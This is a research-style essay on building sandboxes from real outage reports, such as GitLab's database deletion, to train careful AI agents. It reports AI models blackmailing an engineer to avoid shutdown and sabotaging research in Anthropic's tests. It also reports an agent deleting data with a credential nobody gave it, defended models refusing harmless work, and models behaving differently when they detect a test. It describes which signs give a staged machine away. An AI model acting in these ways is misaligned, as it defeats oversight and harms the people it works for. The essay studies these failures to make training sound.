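Fu and colleagues removed all Markdown formatting and phrasing typical of language models from Incident-Arena's task instructions. They kept only the time limit, the submission directions and the information needed for the task. A time limit and submission directions would still be odd in a message to an on-call engineer. The main text of their paper reports no comparison with the uncleaned instructions, so the effect of the cleaning is unknown.

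*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models rely more on context to recognize evaluations, so cleaning up a sandbox's format may help less with them.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by other features of the scenario. Suspicion of the task may be unavoidable in high-stakes situations where models rarely work. To isolate the effect of the other features, the researchers ran ordinary tasks from real coding sessions in the test environment. A builder could give an agent a routine job in the sandbox rebuilt from GitLab's outage report before anything breaks. If the agent is already suspicious, the machines are probably the cause.

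### Hosts and shell history as evidence

A sandbox's machines may be only minutes old, even though their files describe years of use. The table lists signs this mismatch is likely to produce. No study discussed here measures how much each sign influences an agent.

| Sign | What a machine in use usually has | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that are empty or start just before the agent arrives | Weeks of routine messages | Run the load for days, then save the state |
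| Hundreds of files with identical timestamps | Dates from installation, upgrades and later edits | Install and edit in stages |
| Exactly 10,000 users or 4.00 GB of lag | Irregular totals | Let the load produce the numbers |
| A shell history without typing errors | Mistyped, repeated and abandoned commands | Record someone doing routine work |
| Past commands that all concern the outage | Other people's unrelated work | Add scheduled jobs, other accounts and unfinished tasks |

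Some attempts at realism create new signs. Bash, the most common Linux shell, normally stores no timestamps in its history file and adds a session's commands only when the session ends. If the engineer on GitLab's db1 still had a terminal open, that session's commands would normally be missing from the file. A model that adds them, with a timestamp on each line, makes the history easier to read but less believable. An agent could also learn to recognize typing errors inserted at a steady rate.

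Real machines can also look artificial. A newly rented server has short logs and many files dated to the same minute, so these signs never prove that a machine is a sandbox.

### Can people recognise a simulated shell?

Security researchers have tested this with honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so defenders can watch them. In some recent honeypots, a language model writes the output that a Linux shell would print, and no commands run.

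The first study of one such honeypot, shelLM, was *LLM in the Shell* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2023). Its 12 participants, who knew shelLM was a honeypot, ran 226 commands and judged whether each output matched a real shell's. Experts then checked their judgements.

| | Experts: realistic | Experts: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants: realistic | 167 | 1 |
| Participants: flawed | 17 | 41 |

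The reported accuracy of 92% is how often the participants agreed with the experts, (167 + 41) / 226, not how often the shell fooled them. The participants caught 41 of the 42 flawed outputs, which averaged about 3.5 per person. One flawed output was a syntax error in response to `w`, an ordinary command that lists who is logged in. The study had no real shell for comparison.

Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025), in *VelLMes*, randomly assigned 89 people in a university security class to a real Ubuntu system or to shelLM, and told them the system might be a honeypot. Of the 43 who used shelLM, 70% said it was a honeypot, as did 65% of the 46 who used the real system. In total, 46 of the 89 answers (52%) were right, about the same as guessing.

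The warning and the setting had evidently made people suspicious of everything, and some rejected the real system because it had "many files with juicy names" or because the task was too easy. Those who correctly identified shelLM mentioned commands that worked only sometimes and an incomplete list of running processes. A builder should take the complaint about file names seriously too, because tempting names can make real software look staged.

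Other human studies are smaller. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these honeypots, lists studies with 4, 10 and 12 participants. In *SBASH* (2025), nine people used a simulated shell for five minutes and rated its realism. One complained that the arrow and tab keys did not work, and another noticed the slow replies. An agent that sends whole commands would never press those keys, but it might notice the delays.

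Checking several outputs against each other reveals more than judging each one alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReconPotBench*, recorded the outputs of 1,032 three-command sequences on a physical Linux machine, then had language models simulate the same commands. At most 30% of a model's outputs matched the real ones in meaning and form, as judged by another model. Only 7% to 21% of the simulated sequences were consistent throughout, compared with 45% for Cowrie, an older honeypot with scripted answers.

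Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in 30% of sequences about which program owned a connection, but in only 1% of those about the hardware addresses of neighbouring machines. The test is somewhat harsh because the commands were fixed in advance, so a later command could name a device the model had not invented. Wang and colleagues also did not try a system that keeps a separate record of the machine's state. An invented shell history could contain similar contradictions.

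### Careful only where the machine looks staged

Suppose a training set has 1,000 trajectories from newly built outage sandboxes, and in each one the agent checks which server it is on before deleting anything. Another 1,000 come from routine work on machines with long, untidy histories, where nothing was at risk and the agent didn't check. The agent could learn to check before an irreversible command or to check when the machine looks staged, and both rules fit all 2,000 examples equally well. On a live database server with years of logs, only the first rule would lead the agent to check before deleting data.

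The builder can separate a staged appearance from the presence of a hazard by adding routine tasks to the staged machines and hazards to the untidy ones. Both changes need to be in the same training set, because polishing only the dangerous sandboxes would create a new difference between them and the routine ones.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model in 2025 to behave differently in a test. They then changed its internal activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users.

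Fine-tuning on an agent's written reasoning can strengthen the wrong rule. If the agent writes that it had better check the host name because the machine is probably a test, fine-tuning directly teaches it to connect checking with being tested. A trainer can discard such trajectories, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. In a set of honesty tests, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

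### When noticing does no harm

Noticing that a sandbox is artificial doesn't matter if the model behaves well both there and in real use. There is some support for this view. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found across 37 open models that the ability to detect a test was only weakly related to how much a model's behaviour changed. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But the note in *Value Leakage* had a large effect, so this isn't true of every model and task.

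To find out for a particular model, a builder can make two versions of each sandbox, one with obvious signs and one without, and compare how often the agent acts unsafely:

D = unsafe rate without signs − unsafe rate with signs

If D is close to zero, noticing that the sandbox is artificial does no harm in these sandboxes. If D is well above zero, the agent is careful mainly where the machine looks staged. Both versions need the same task, hazard and useful evidence, because D will also measure any differences in these. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, the builder would need about 430 attempts per version, covering many different outages, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

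The cleaner version is still a sandbox. For a comparison with real use, a company could take a recorded session from its own servers, stop it just before a risky command, and prompt the trained model for the next command without running it. If the model checks the host name as often there as in the sandboxes, its caution has carried over at least that far, though the comparison covers only a single step.

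## Two training experiments on what agents learn from incidental details

An agent that checks a server's host name may be responding to the danger or to an incidental detail, such as a sign that it is being tested. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two influences by planting a known cue in the training questions, then testing the agent on the same questions with and without the cue. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of training material to see which made good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations. Neither experiment involved outages, so both are relevant only to the last step, where an agent is trained on the examples.

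### A cue planted in the questions

Yang and colleagues gave an agent two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter, and trained it on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, where a search usually helps, and half were maths problems from DeepMath, where running code usually helps.

In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three cues suggested searching: a label resembling a web index entry, the tag `[REFERENCE]`, and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, a format common in search-based systems. Three suggested code: the header of a notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the tag `[CODE]`. None of the cues changed which tool a question required.

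The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training lasted 30 steps of 64 questions, so each question came up about twice.

The measure of cue learning is the difference between two rates on the same questions:

Δ = P(tool | question with cue) − P(tool | same question without cue)

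A positive Δ counts as spurious only if the tool does not help with those questions, since otherwise the cue might have prompted the agent to do something useful. The researchers therefore tested the search cues on maths problems from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Cue on the factual training questions | DeepMath search rate, with and without cue | Δ | GSM8K search rate, with and without cue | Δ |
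|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |
| `[REFERENCE]` | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |

Models trained on the same questions without any cue changed their search rate by less than 2 points when the cue appeared in a test. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from training rather than from the label's natural meaning.

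### Which cues took hold

Attaching the code cues to the maths questions had little effect. The most effective cue, the first line of a script, raised the agent's use of Python on factual questions by only 5.2 points, and it had nearly the same effect on models trained without it.

One possible reason is that the agent had barely learned the maths task. Its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. Another is that the code cues were weaker. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers moved the code cues to factual questions and the search cues to maths.

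| | Cue on factual questions (task learned well) | Cue on maths questions (task barely learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue suggests searching | Unneeded searches: +7.7 to +39.2 | Unneeded Python: −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Cue suggests code | Unneeded searches: 0.0 to +3.5 | Unneeded Python: −0.3 to +5.2 |

Only the combination in which the agent had learned the tool and the cue's meaning fit the tool produced a large effect, out of four tested. Yang and colleagues conclude that becoming competent with a tool makes an agent more susceptible to false reasons for using it. But they compared only one tool that the agent learned with one that it didn't, and the two tasks differ in other ways. The evidence that the cue's meaning matters is stronger, because it comes from comparing different cues on the same factual questions.

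The strength of the link between cue and search also mattered. The researchers varied the share of questions with the answer-tag cue that called for a search. On DeepMath, Δ was 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, then between 0 and 2.1 at 70% or less. The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but its position is uncertain because each point comes from a single run with one cue.

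### Why the final answer hides the habit

An unneeded search usually does no visible harm. The agent reads the results, ignores them and solves the problem anyway. With the web index label, the agent searched more than 40 times as often but still answered 83.0% of the GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 84.4% without the label.

Suppose the agent solves 84% of the problems whether or not it searches first. Its average reward at a search rate of 1% is

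0.01 × 0.84 + 0.99 × 0.84 = 0.84

and at a search rate of 40% it is

0.40 × 0.84 + 0.60 × 0.84 = 0.84

Training on the final answer therefore does not penalize the habit, and a test that scores only the final answer would not reveal it.

Accuracy did fall with one cue, the answer-tag instruction. After training with it, the agent solved 81.6% of GSM8K problems when the instruction was present and 93.4% when it was absent. This 11.8-point gap is larger than the 9.5% search rate, so unneeded searches can't easily explain all of it, and the accuracy scores alone don't identify the cause.

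A verifier that examines only the final state of GitLab's servers would have the same weakness. An agent that deletes the data directory on db2 without checking, and happens to be right, leaves the same files as one that checked first.

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by scoring each tool call. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each unnecessary call cost half a point:

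reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

A correct answer earned 0.5 if the agent made one needless search and nothing if it made two. Under this reward, Δ fell to between 0 and 0.3 points, and accuracy on maths held up. But the published results for this reward cover only maths questions. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have produced the same figures, so it is unclear whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

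This judge would also be a poor choice for outage training, because its instructions list double-checking as unnecessary. Checking the host name before deleting a directory is double-checking, and it usually confirms what the agent already believed. A judge for outage sandboxes would have to assess whether the check was worthwhile given what the agent knew at the time, not whether the agent could have succeeded without it.

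The experiment used short questions with the cues in the prompt, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per condition. A trajectory from a rebuilt outage, by contrast, may contain hundreds of lines of output with incidental details throughout, and the agent would often learn by imitation. Nobody appears to have run the same paired test on agents trained to imitate long shell sessions.

Imitation could make the problem better or worse. It trains the agent directly on each recorded step, so a demonstration in which the cue appears and the agent does not search is a clear counterexample. When only the final answer is rewarded, the agent learns much less from the same question, because searching is not penalized. But imitation also trains the agent to copy every unnecessary step in the demonstrations, whatever prompted it.

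### Comparable results from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on cues of this kind on simpler tasks. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify short texts. They chose 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the text or the tense of its first verb, always appeared with the same label. They then tested the model on examples without that link.

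They also trained a second version of each model to write a short reason before its answer, using reasons written by people. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across four cues, compared with training on data without the cue.

| Task | Answer only | Reason, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more plausible sentence | 5.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Checking a factual claim | 15.1 points | 6.0 points |
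| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 20.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Recognising offensive posts | 11.2 points | 4.7 points |

Writing a reason first reduced the damage on all four tasks, but sometimes only slightly. When long posts were always offensive in the training data, accuracy on ordinary posts fell from 79.0% to 50.4%, about the level of guessing. With reasons, it fell from 75.0% to 53.4%. Writing reasons also lowered scores by 1 to 4 points on three of the tasks when the data contained no cue.

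Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022), however, had earlier concluded in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that training a model to explain itself can make it less robust. According to Ludan and colleagues, both studies found that larger models benefit more. This is encouraging for current models, but GPT-3 is now very old and none of these tasks required the model to act.

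Planted patterns do not always lower a model's accuracy. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models of three sizes on maths, document questions and instructions with constraints, using three training methods. When they raised the share of contaminated examples from 10% to 90%, accuracy often fell, but it rose in some maths runs with supervised fine-tuning. Most of their patterns were in the answers, such as a date that every correct answer contained, so the results are better evidence of what a model copies than of what prompts it to act.

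A closer match is an experiment on models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave such models two harmless multiple-choice questions in one prompt. Before the defence training, Mistral failed to answer 2.7% of the first questions and 2.3% of the second. After supervised fine-tuning with StruQ, it failed to answer 2.4% of the first and 62.2% of the second. With SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer one response over another, the figures were 1.1% and 89.6%.

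The models probably learned to treat whatever comes last as a likely attack, because attacks in the training data usually come after the legitimate request. The researchers did not test this directly by retraining the models with attacks in other positions. They also counted any response without a recognisable second answer as a refusal, so some of the failures may have been omissions rather than refusals.

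In outage training, an agent could easily learn to use a command's position in the session as a cue for caution. If every session builds up to one dangerous command near the end, the agent might learn to be careful only after forty commands and stay careless when the dangerous command comes third.

### Agents that fail before they see a threat

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested the same defences on agents with tools. They used 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work. At the first step, before any tool had returned text that could contain an attack, ordinary Llama and Mistral models failed to produce a usable action in 2% to 3% of tasks. Versions trained with SecAlign or StruQ failed to do so in 46% to 77% of tasks.

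The kind of failure depended on the method. SecAlign models usually refused, and one said it could not open files even though its instructions listed tools for doing so. StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software could not read. Models could sometimes recover from an early failure. The Llama model with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of all tasks, compared with 87% for the original model. The Mistral model with SecAlign completed 1%, compared with 51% for the original.

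The failures show that safety training can damage harmless work, but not that the models had learned surface features, because a malformed command looks more like a lost skill than a response to a cue. Better evidence comes from harmless technical texts that contain words such as "bypass" or "override". The Llama model with SecAlign refused 1 of 30 such texts on general topics and 14 of 31 on security topics, which suggests that a suspicious word in a text about security could trigger a refusal.

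The researchers had selected these texts partly because defended models refused them, so the refusal rates don't show how often the models refuse technical writing in general. They also did not alter the training data to see whether the refusals changed, so surface learning is a plausible but untested explanation. The damage is also avoidable, since Meta SecAlign, a later version from Meta, failed at the first step in only 5% of tasks and completed about as many as an undefended Llama model.

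For outages, this is a reason to measure whether agents complete ordinary repairs as well as whether they are cautious, because an agent that avoids deleting the wrong database by refusing to touch any database also can't repair replication.

### Training on actions and on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced fictional workplace dilemmas. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, to compare ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

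The researchers first trained on situations much like the tests. A model generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept only those in which the AI declined to act unethically. Training on these transcripts still reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

Next they changed how the model wrote its responses. While generating each transcript, they added an instruction to think carefully, respect rules and be open about uncertainty, then removed it before training. The resulting responses contained more reasoning about why the tempting action was wrong. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and results were similar when every training set contained 8,000 transcripts.

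The last step was to change the situations so that a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, which left the model with nothing to sabotage and no tools to use. A model drafted each answer in this new material, then rewrote it to agree more closely with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its models should think and behave.

| Training material for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
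|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, correct action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, fuller reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, fuller reasons, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

Training on the advice matched the best result from training on test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour. Training on the test-like dilemmas had reduced misbehaviour on the tests without improving the audit results, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations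 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

The last row shows that changing the situation was not enough, since training on the advice without the final rewrite barely improved on no training. The quality of the response mattered most, although the rewrite may have changed the advice itself as well as the reasons behind it. The comparison of test-like transcripts is similarly ambiguous. The AI also gives a reason for refusing in a published example without the added instruction, so the experiment compares fuller reasons with thinner ones. The added instruction also asked for particular values, such as transparency and deference to people.

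"Reasons" here means explanations in the visible response. The researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning for all of this material.

Two other methods also used training material unlike the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further trial on a smaller class of model, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, although no task needed the tools, made test scores improve faster during reinforcement learning.

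Kutasov and colleagues warn that they don't fully understand why some of these methods work, that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that other companies may get different results. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from gaming its rewards when the training environment encourages it.

### Which details should prompt the check

Suppose a builder wants to record an agent at the last safe point in the GitLab outage, when it is about to clear a data directory on the primary server, having mistaken it for the standby. In a good demonstration, the agent pauses, checks which server it is on, finds the mistake and switches to the standby. Many details of the session appear just before the pause, but only some of them are reasons for it.

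| Feature of the session | Should it prompt the check? |
|---|---|
| The command erases data, and the agent has not found a usable backup | Yes |
| The agent has been working on two servers with nearly identical prompts | Yes |
| The plan depends on something the agent has assumed but not confirmed | Yes |
| The prompt contains `db1` | No, though it helps to answer the check |
| The standby is 4 GB behind | No |
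| Spammers attacked earlier in the evening | No |
| A login message says "production" | It adds to the stakes, but its absence does not make the command safe |

The last row may be the most dangerous if the results on tool use carry over. The strongest cues in that experiment had a meaning that fitted the action, and a warning banner fits caution much better than 4 GB of lag does. A language model filling gaps is likely to invent such warnings, because a label such as "production" or a note saying "be careful here" makes the scene more coherent. Current agents already know how to display a host name, so they could learn to do it only where there is a warning. GitLab's engineer had no such warning, and an agent most needs the habit of checking on machines like that.

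The paired test from *Spurious Tool Use* transfers directly:

Δ_check = P(check | session with the detail) − P(check | same session without it)

Δ_check should be near zero for an incidental detail and large for a real reason to check. If the agent checks before deleting a directory but not before listing one, the irreversible command is probably prompting the check. If it checks on `db1` but not on `orders-primary`, it has learned to respond to the server's name. The builder has to count the checks directly, since an agent can skip one and still finish with both servers intact. The number of varied examples needed to break a false link has to be calculated separately.

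### Whether to state the reason

The evidence favours stating the reason before the command. In the text classification experiments, the reason came first, so it could shape the answer, whereas a reason added afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's confession, cannot.

The content of the agent's explanation matters as much as its position. At GitLab, the agent might write that the command will erase the directory, and that it has been switching between two servers and hasn't confirmed which one this is. At PocketOS, it might write that it found the token in an unrelated file, doesn't know which environments use the volume, and has seen no way to undo the deletion. Both explanations describe what the agent can see and what could go wrong. "This is db1, so I should be careful" also explains the pause, but it wrongly ties caution to the server's name.

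If the model that writes these explanations has read the outage report, its explanations may mention that the terminal is connected to the primary before the agent has checked. The trained agent would then learn to assert facts it has no evidence for. The builder can prevent this by showing the model only the session up to the point being explained, then discarding any explanation that mentions something not yet on the screen.

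The demonstration should continue after the check. An agent that only stops and explains the danger demonstrates refusal, and *The Autonomy Tax* shows how badly refusal can spread to harmless work in defended models. In the GitLab case, the agent should then repair the standby, and in the PocketOS case it should report the mismatch.

There is good reason to doubt that Anthropic's results apply here, because its tests measured whether a model would knowingly do harm to reach a goal. GitLab's engineer had no such goal. He believed he was on another machine, and better values would not have corrected that belief. Teaching an agent why deletion is risky might still help by giving it a reason to look for its own mistakes, but the blackmail tests provide no evidence of that. The PocketOS case is closer to what Anthropic measured, since the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the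 task.

A builder could test this with three training sets based on GitLab's outage. The first would show only the correct commands, and the second would add the reasons for them. The third would mix in conversations in which an engineer asks for advice, such as whether to empty a standby's data directory before making a new copy. These conversations are easy to produce because they need no sandbox. All three agents would then attempt the PocketOS sandboxes, which have no `db1`, replication lag or data directory. The builder would count how often each agent finds out what a volume contains before trying to delete it.

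## Testing whether the sandbox fails for the documented reason

Comparing agents trained on the GitLab sandbox would mean little if the sandbox failed for a reason other than the one in the outage report. The checks in the preceding cases can't rule this out.

| Check | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs | CVE-GENIE's critic reads the installation log | Whether the system can fail at all |
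| The task is feasible | A search program completes tasks on generated websites | Whether the obstacle is the reported one |
| The fault takes effect | CVE-GENIE's verifier confirms that the flaw did its damage | Whether a different cause would look the same |
| The fix passes and inaction fails | Oracle and no-op runs in Incident-Arena and SETA | Whether the fix was necessary |

A sandbox can pass all four checks and still fail for a different reason than the one in the outage report. Suppose a language model building the GitLab sandbox stops replication by giving db2 the wrong password, and sets db1 to keep 1,000 old log files, or about 16 GB. The servers run, and an agent can repair them. After the spam adds 4 GB of changes, the lag alert goes off and db2 receives nothing, as at GitLab. A script that corrects the password, empties db2 and copies the database again passes, and a run that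 does nothing fails.

But db1 still has every log file that db2 needs, so db2 could have recovered once the password was corrected. At GitLab, db2 couldn't recover without a fresh copy. The deletion serves no purpose in this sandbox, and an agent that imitated the script would learn to erase a usable copy of the data because of a bad password.

### How researchers recognise the same failure

Researchers who reproduce bugs in distributed systems must decide when two failures are the same. *Efficient Reproduction of Fault-Induced Failures in Distributed Systems with Feedback-Driven Fault Injection* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Anduril, a tool that injects one candidate fault per run until the failure reappears. The user supplies the software, a log from the failure, a workload and a test for the main symptoms, and Anduril counts the failure as reproduced when that test passes.

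By that standard, it reproduced all 22 failures, which came from five widely used systems, in a median of 8 minutes and 11 rounds of injection. None of the workloads caused its failure without an injected fault. Developers had already resolved every case, so the researchers could base their symptom tests on known causes.

One case involved a server in HBase, a distributed database, that hung for hours after a brief storage fault. The thread that writes its log was alive but stuck, and developers needed 19 days to work out why. Killing that thread at the right moment would produce the same timeout for a different reason, so the symptom test required both the timeout message and evidence that the server was waiting at a particular point in the code. The operation at fault ran more than 1,000 times in the workload, but only two of those runs could produce the failure.

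Even a careful symptom test can accept a failure with a different cause. In five of the 22 cases, Anduril's results led to root causes that the developers had missed. In one, the developers had blamed lost network messages and added retries. Anduril traced the failure to an earlier disk fault that had stopped the database from creating the container for its tables, so retrying could not help. The original patches didn't work in four of the five cases. If a sandbox fails for a different reason than the report gives, the report may be wrong.

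*Rose* (Amaro, Fonseca and Matos, 2026) relies more on repetition. The tool records crashes, pauses, network silences and failed requests to the operating system on the production machines. It discards failed requests that also occur in a healthy run and injects the remaining faults in their original order. When the failure reappears, Rose repeats the run ten times, with a target reproduction rate of 80%.

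Rose reproduced 20 bugs in eight systems, although three of the bugs appeared in only 70% to 73% of runs on average. For one bug in the database extension RedisRaft, the researchers' handwritten sequence of faults reproduced the failure about once in 100 attempts. Rose's version reproduced it every time because it crashed a server while that server was running a specific function. Requiring eight failures in ten runs is still a loose standard, because a sandbox with a true failure rate of only 60% would meet it about one time in six.

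For the repair benchmark in *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 60 old bugs and required each hidden test to fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code. They dropped any case whose test was still unreliable after five rounds of improvement. The tests accept any repair that stops the failure, which is fair to the agent. But as *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) points out, a patch may suppress a symptom without fixing its cause.

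None of these success rates applies to outage reports, because Anduril starts from a log of the failure and Rose from a trace it recorded in production, and a public report usually comes with neither. A builder can still borrow the criteria of exact symptoms, a healthy baseline, the original order of faults, and repeated runs.

### Six tests of the mechanism

A mechanism check applies these criteria to the whole chain of causes in a report, c₁ → c₂ → … → cₙ, where c₁ is the trigger and tᵢ is the time when event cᵢ first appears.

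| Test | The sandbox passes if |
|---|---|
| Order | After the trigger, the documented symptoms appear with t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ |
| Baseline | Without c₁, the system stays healthy |
| Link | With the step from cᵢ to cᵢ₊₁ blocked, the events up to cᵢ still occur and the later ones do not |
| Remedy | Repairs that failed in the outage fail here, and the one that worked works |
| Rival | Measurements exclude other causes of the same symptoms, including the injector |
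| Repeat | The results hold over repeated runs and plausible settings |

The link test is the main addition to what Anduril does, since Anduril judges a run by its final symptoms.

Failures that sustain themselves need a second round of link tests. *CSnake* (2026) deals with these loops, in which faults spread between components and return to where they started, as in an AWS outage in July 2024. Blocking a link before the trigger shows whether the loop can start without it, and blocking the link during the failure shows whether the loop can continue without it.

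### GitLab's chain, link by link

Most steps in GitLab's chain of causes are mechanical, so a tester can check each of those with a command or a log entry. The *Replication* page of the PostgreSQL 9.5 manual describes several of the settings involved, which work the same way in 9.6.

| Link | What decides it | How to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and the account removal increase writes | Two readings of `pg_current_xlog_location()` on db1, divided by the time between them, give about 12 MB/s | Run only the ordinary load |
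| db2 falls behind | db1's position minus `pg_last_xlog_receive_location()` on db2 reaches about 4 GB | Lift the bandwidth limit |
| db1 removes log files that db2 needs | db2's log reports a removed segment, and the file is missing from `pg_xlog` on db1 | Set `wal_keep_segments` to 500, or 8 GB |
| db2 needs a new copy | Restarting db2 brings back the same error | Give db2 an archive containing the missing files |
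| The copy waits silently | `pg_stat_replication` on db1 lists it as `backup`, and no data arrives until the checkpoint ends | Run `pg_basebackup` with `-c fast` |
| Abandoned copies use up the connections | `pg_stat_replication` has three rows, and db1 refuses another attempt | Let each attempt finish |
| db1 fails to restart | db1's log reports a semaphore error, and `sysctl kernel.sem` shows the limit | Allow more than 501 semaphore sets |

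The order test can require only what GitLab's accounts agree on, such as a silent wait after the restart.

For the baseline test, the builder keeps the 5 MB/s bandwidth limit and runs only ordinary traffic, for example at 2 MB/s. If db2 still falls behind, the limit is causing the failure even without the spam.

The link test also shows that neither the shortage of replication connections nor the failed restart is necessary for the wait that preceded the second deletion, though the timeline can suggest otherwise. If the builder raises the semaphore limit, db1 restarts with 8,000 connections, but the next copy still waits silently. The copy also waits silently if db1 allows 32 replication connections from the start. The two problems may still have affected the engineer's judgement, because according to the live notes saved by zph, much of the frustration that night came from the sudden problem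 with 8,000 connections. The builder should keep both problems in the sandbox but not expect blocking them to prevent the deletion.

In the last link of the causal chain, the copying tool's silence led an engineer to clear the directory again, on the wrong server. A script that runs the delete command on db1 can confirm the damage but not why the engineer ran the command. The builder can instead run agents in two versions of the sandbox that differ only in the copying tool, one with the program from 9.6.0 and the other with the newest 9.6 program, whose verbose output explains the delay. dbi services shows that in release 10 the message includes the words "waiting for checkpoint to complete".

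If agents try to clear the directory equally often in both versions, the silence does not cause the attempts. This result is quite possible, because a current model may already have learned that the tool waits for a checkpoint. In that case, the sandbox would reproduce the conditions of the outage without the confusion.

### Remedies that failed and remedies that worked

Running `pg_basebackup` again should produce no output, as before. Raising `max_wal_senders` to 32 should stop the refusals, but the tool should still hang, and strace should show only that it is waiting. Cutting `max_connections` to 2,000 should let db1 start. Letting the copy run uninterrupted for ten minutes should also work, though this remedy is only implied, since nobody completed it that night.

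After the deletion, the sandbox must have no daily backups but must have a usable copy on staging. GitLab's staging copy was incomplete because the procedure for filling staging removed all webhooks, which send automatic messages to other services, so that tests could not trigger them. According to *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, engineers recovered the webhooks from a second copy of the snapshot. They also advanced every ID counter by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse IDs from the lost hours. Recovery is too easy in a sandbox where one copy command restores everything.

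### Ruling out rival causes

One measurement is enough to check some rival explanations. If db2 receives the write-ahead log quickly but replays it slowly, `pg_last_xlog_receive_location()` will be far ahead of `pg_last_xlog_replay_location()`. A wrong password produces an authentication error in the server log instead of a missing-segment error.

The PostgreSQL developer Simon Riggs raised a less obvious possible cause in his reply on EnterpriseDB's site. He had recently fixed a bug that could make replication hang for up to a minute, but he did not know whether GitLab had encountered it. At 12 MB/s, one such hang would add at most 720 MB to the lag. A sandbox on 9.6.0 may contain the same bug, so the builder should repeat the run with a later 9.6 release on both servers and only the copying tool from 9.6.0. If db1 still removes files that db2 needs, the failure doesn't depend on the bug.

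Riggs attributed the shortage of connections to an old connection left by an abrupt shutdown of the standby. In `pg_stat_replication`, that connection would appear as `streaming` or `catchup`, whereas an abandoned copy appears as `backup`. By default, PostgreSQL closes a replication connection after 60 seconds of inactivity. Unless GitLab had changed that setting, the old connection could have blocked new attempts only briefly, which makes abandoned copies the more likely explanation.

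The injector is harder to rule out, because GitLab never explained why db2 received the log so slowly. In *replay_location meaning in pg_stat_replication*, Beausoleil quotes advice from the 9.1 manual that a large gap between the log written and the log sent may indicate a heavily loaded primary. A bandwidth limit creates the same gap, since db1 can't send faster than the network allows. The builder can remove the limit and slow db2's disk instead. If the later events don't change, they don't depend on which injector is used, though the real reason for db2's slowness remains unknown.

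### Repeated runs and invented settings

If all 20 runs fail through the documented chain, the true rate of such failures is at least 86% with 95% confidence. If there are only 10 runs and all fail this way, the lower bound drops to 74%.

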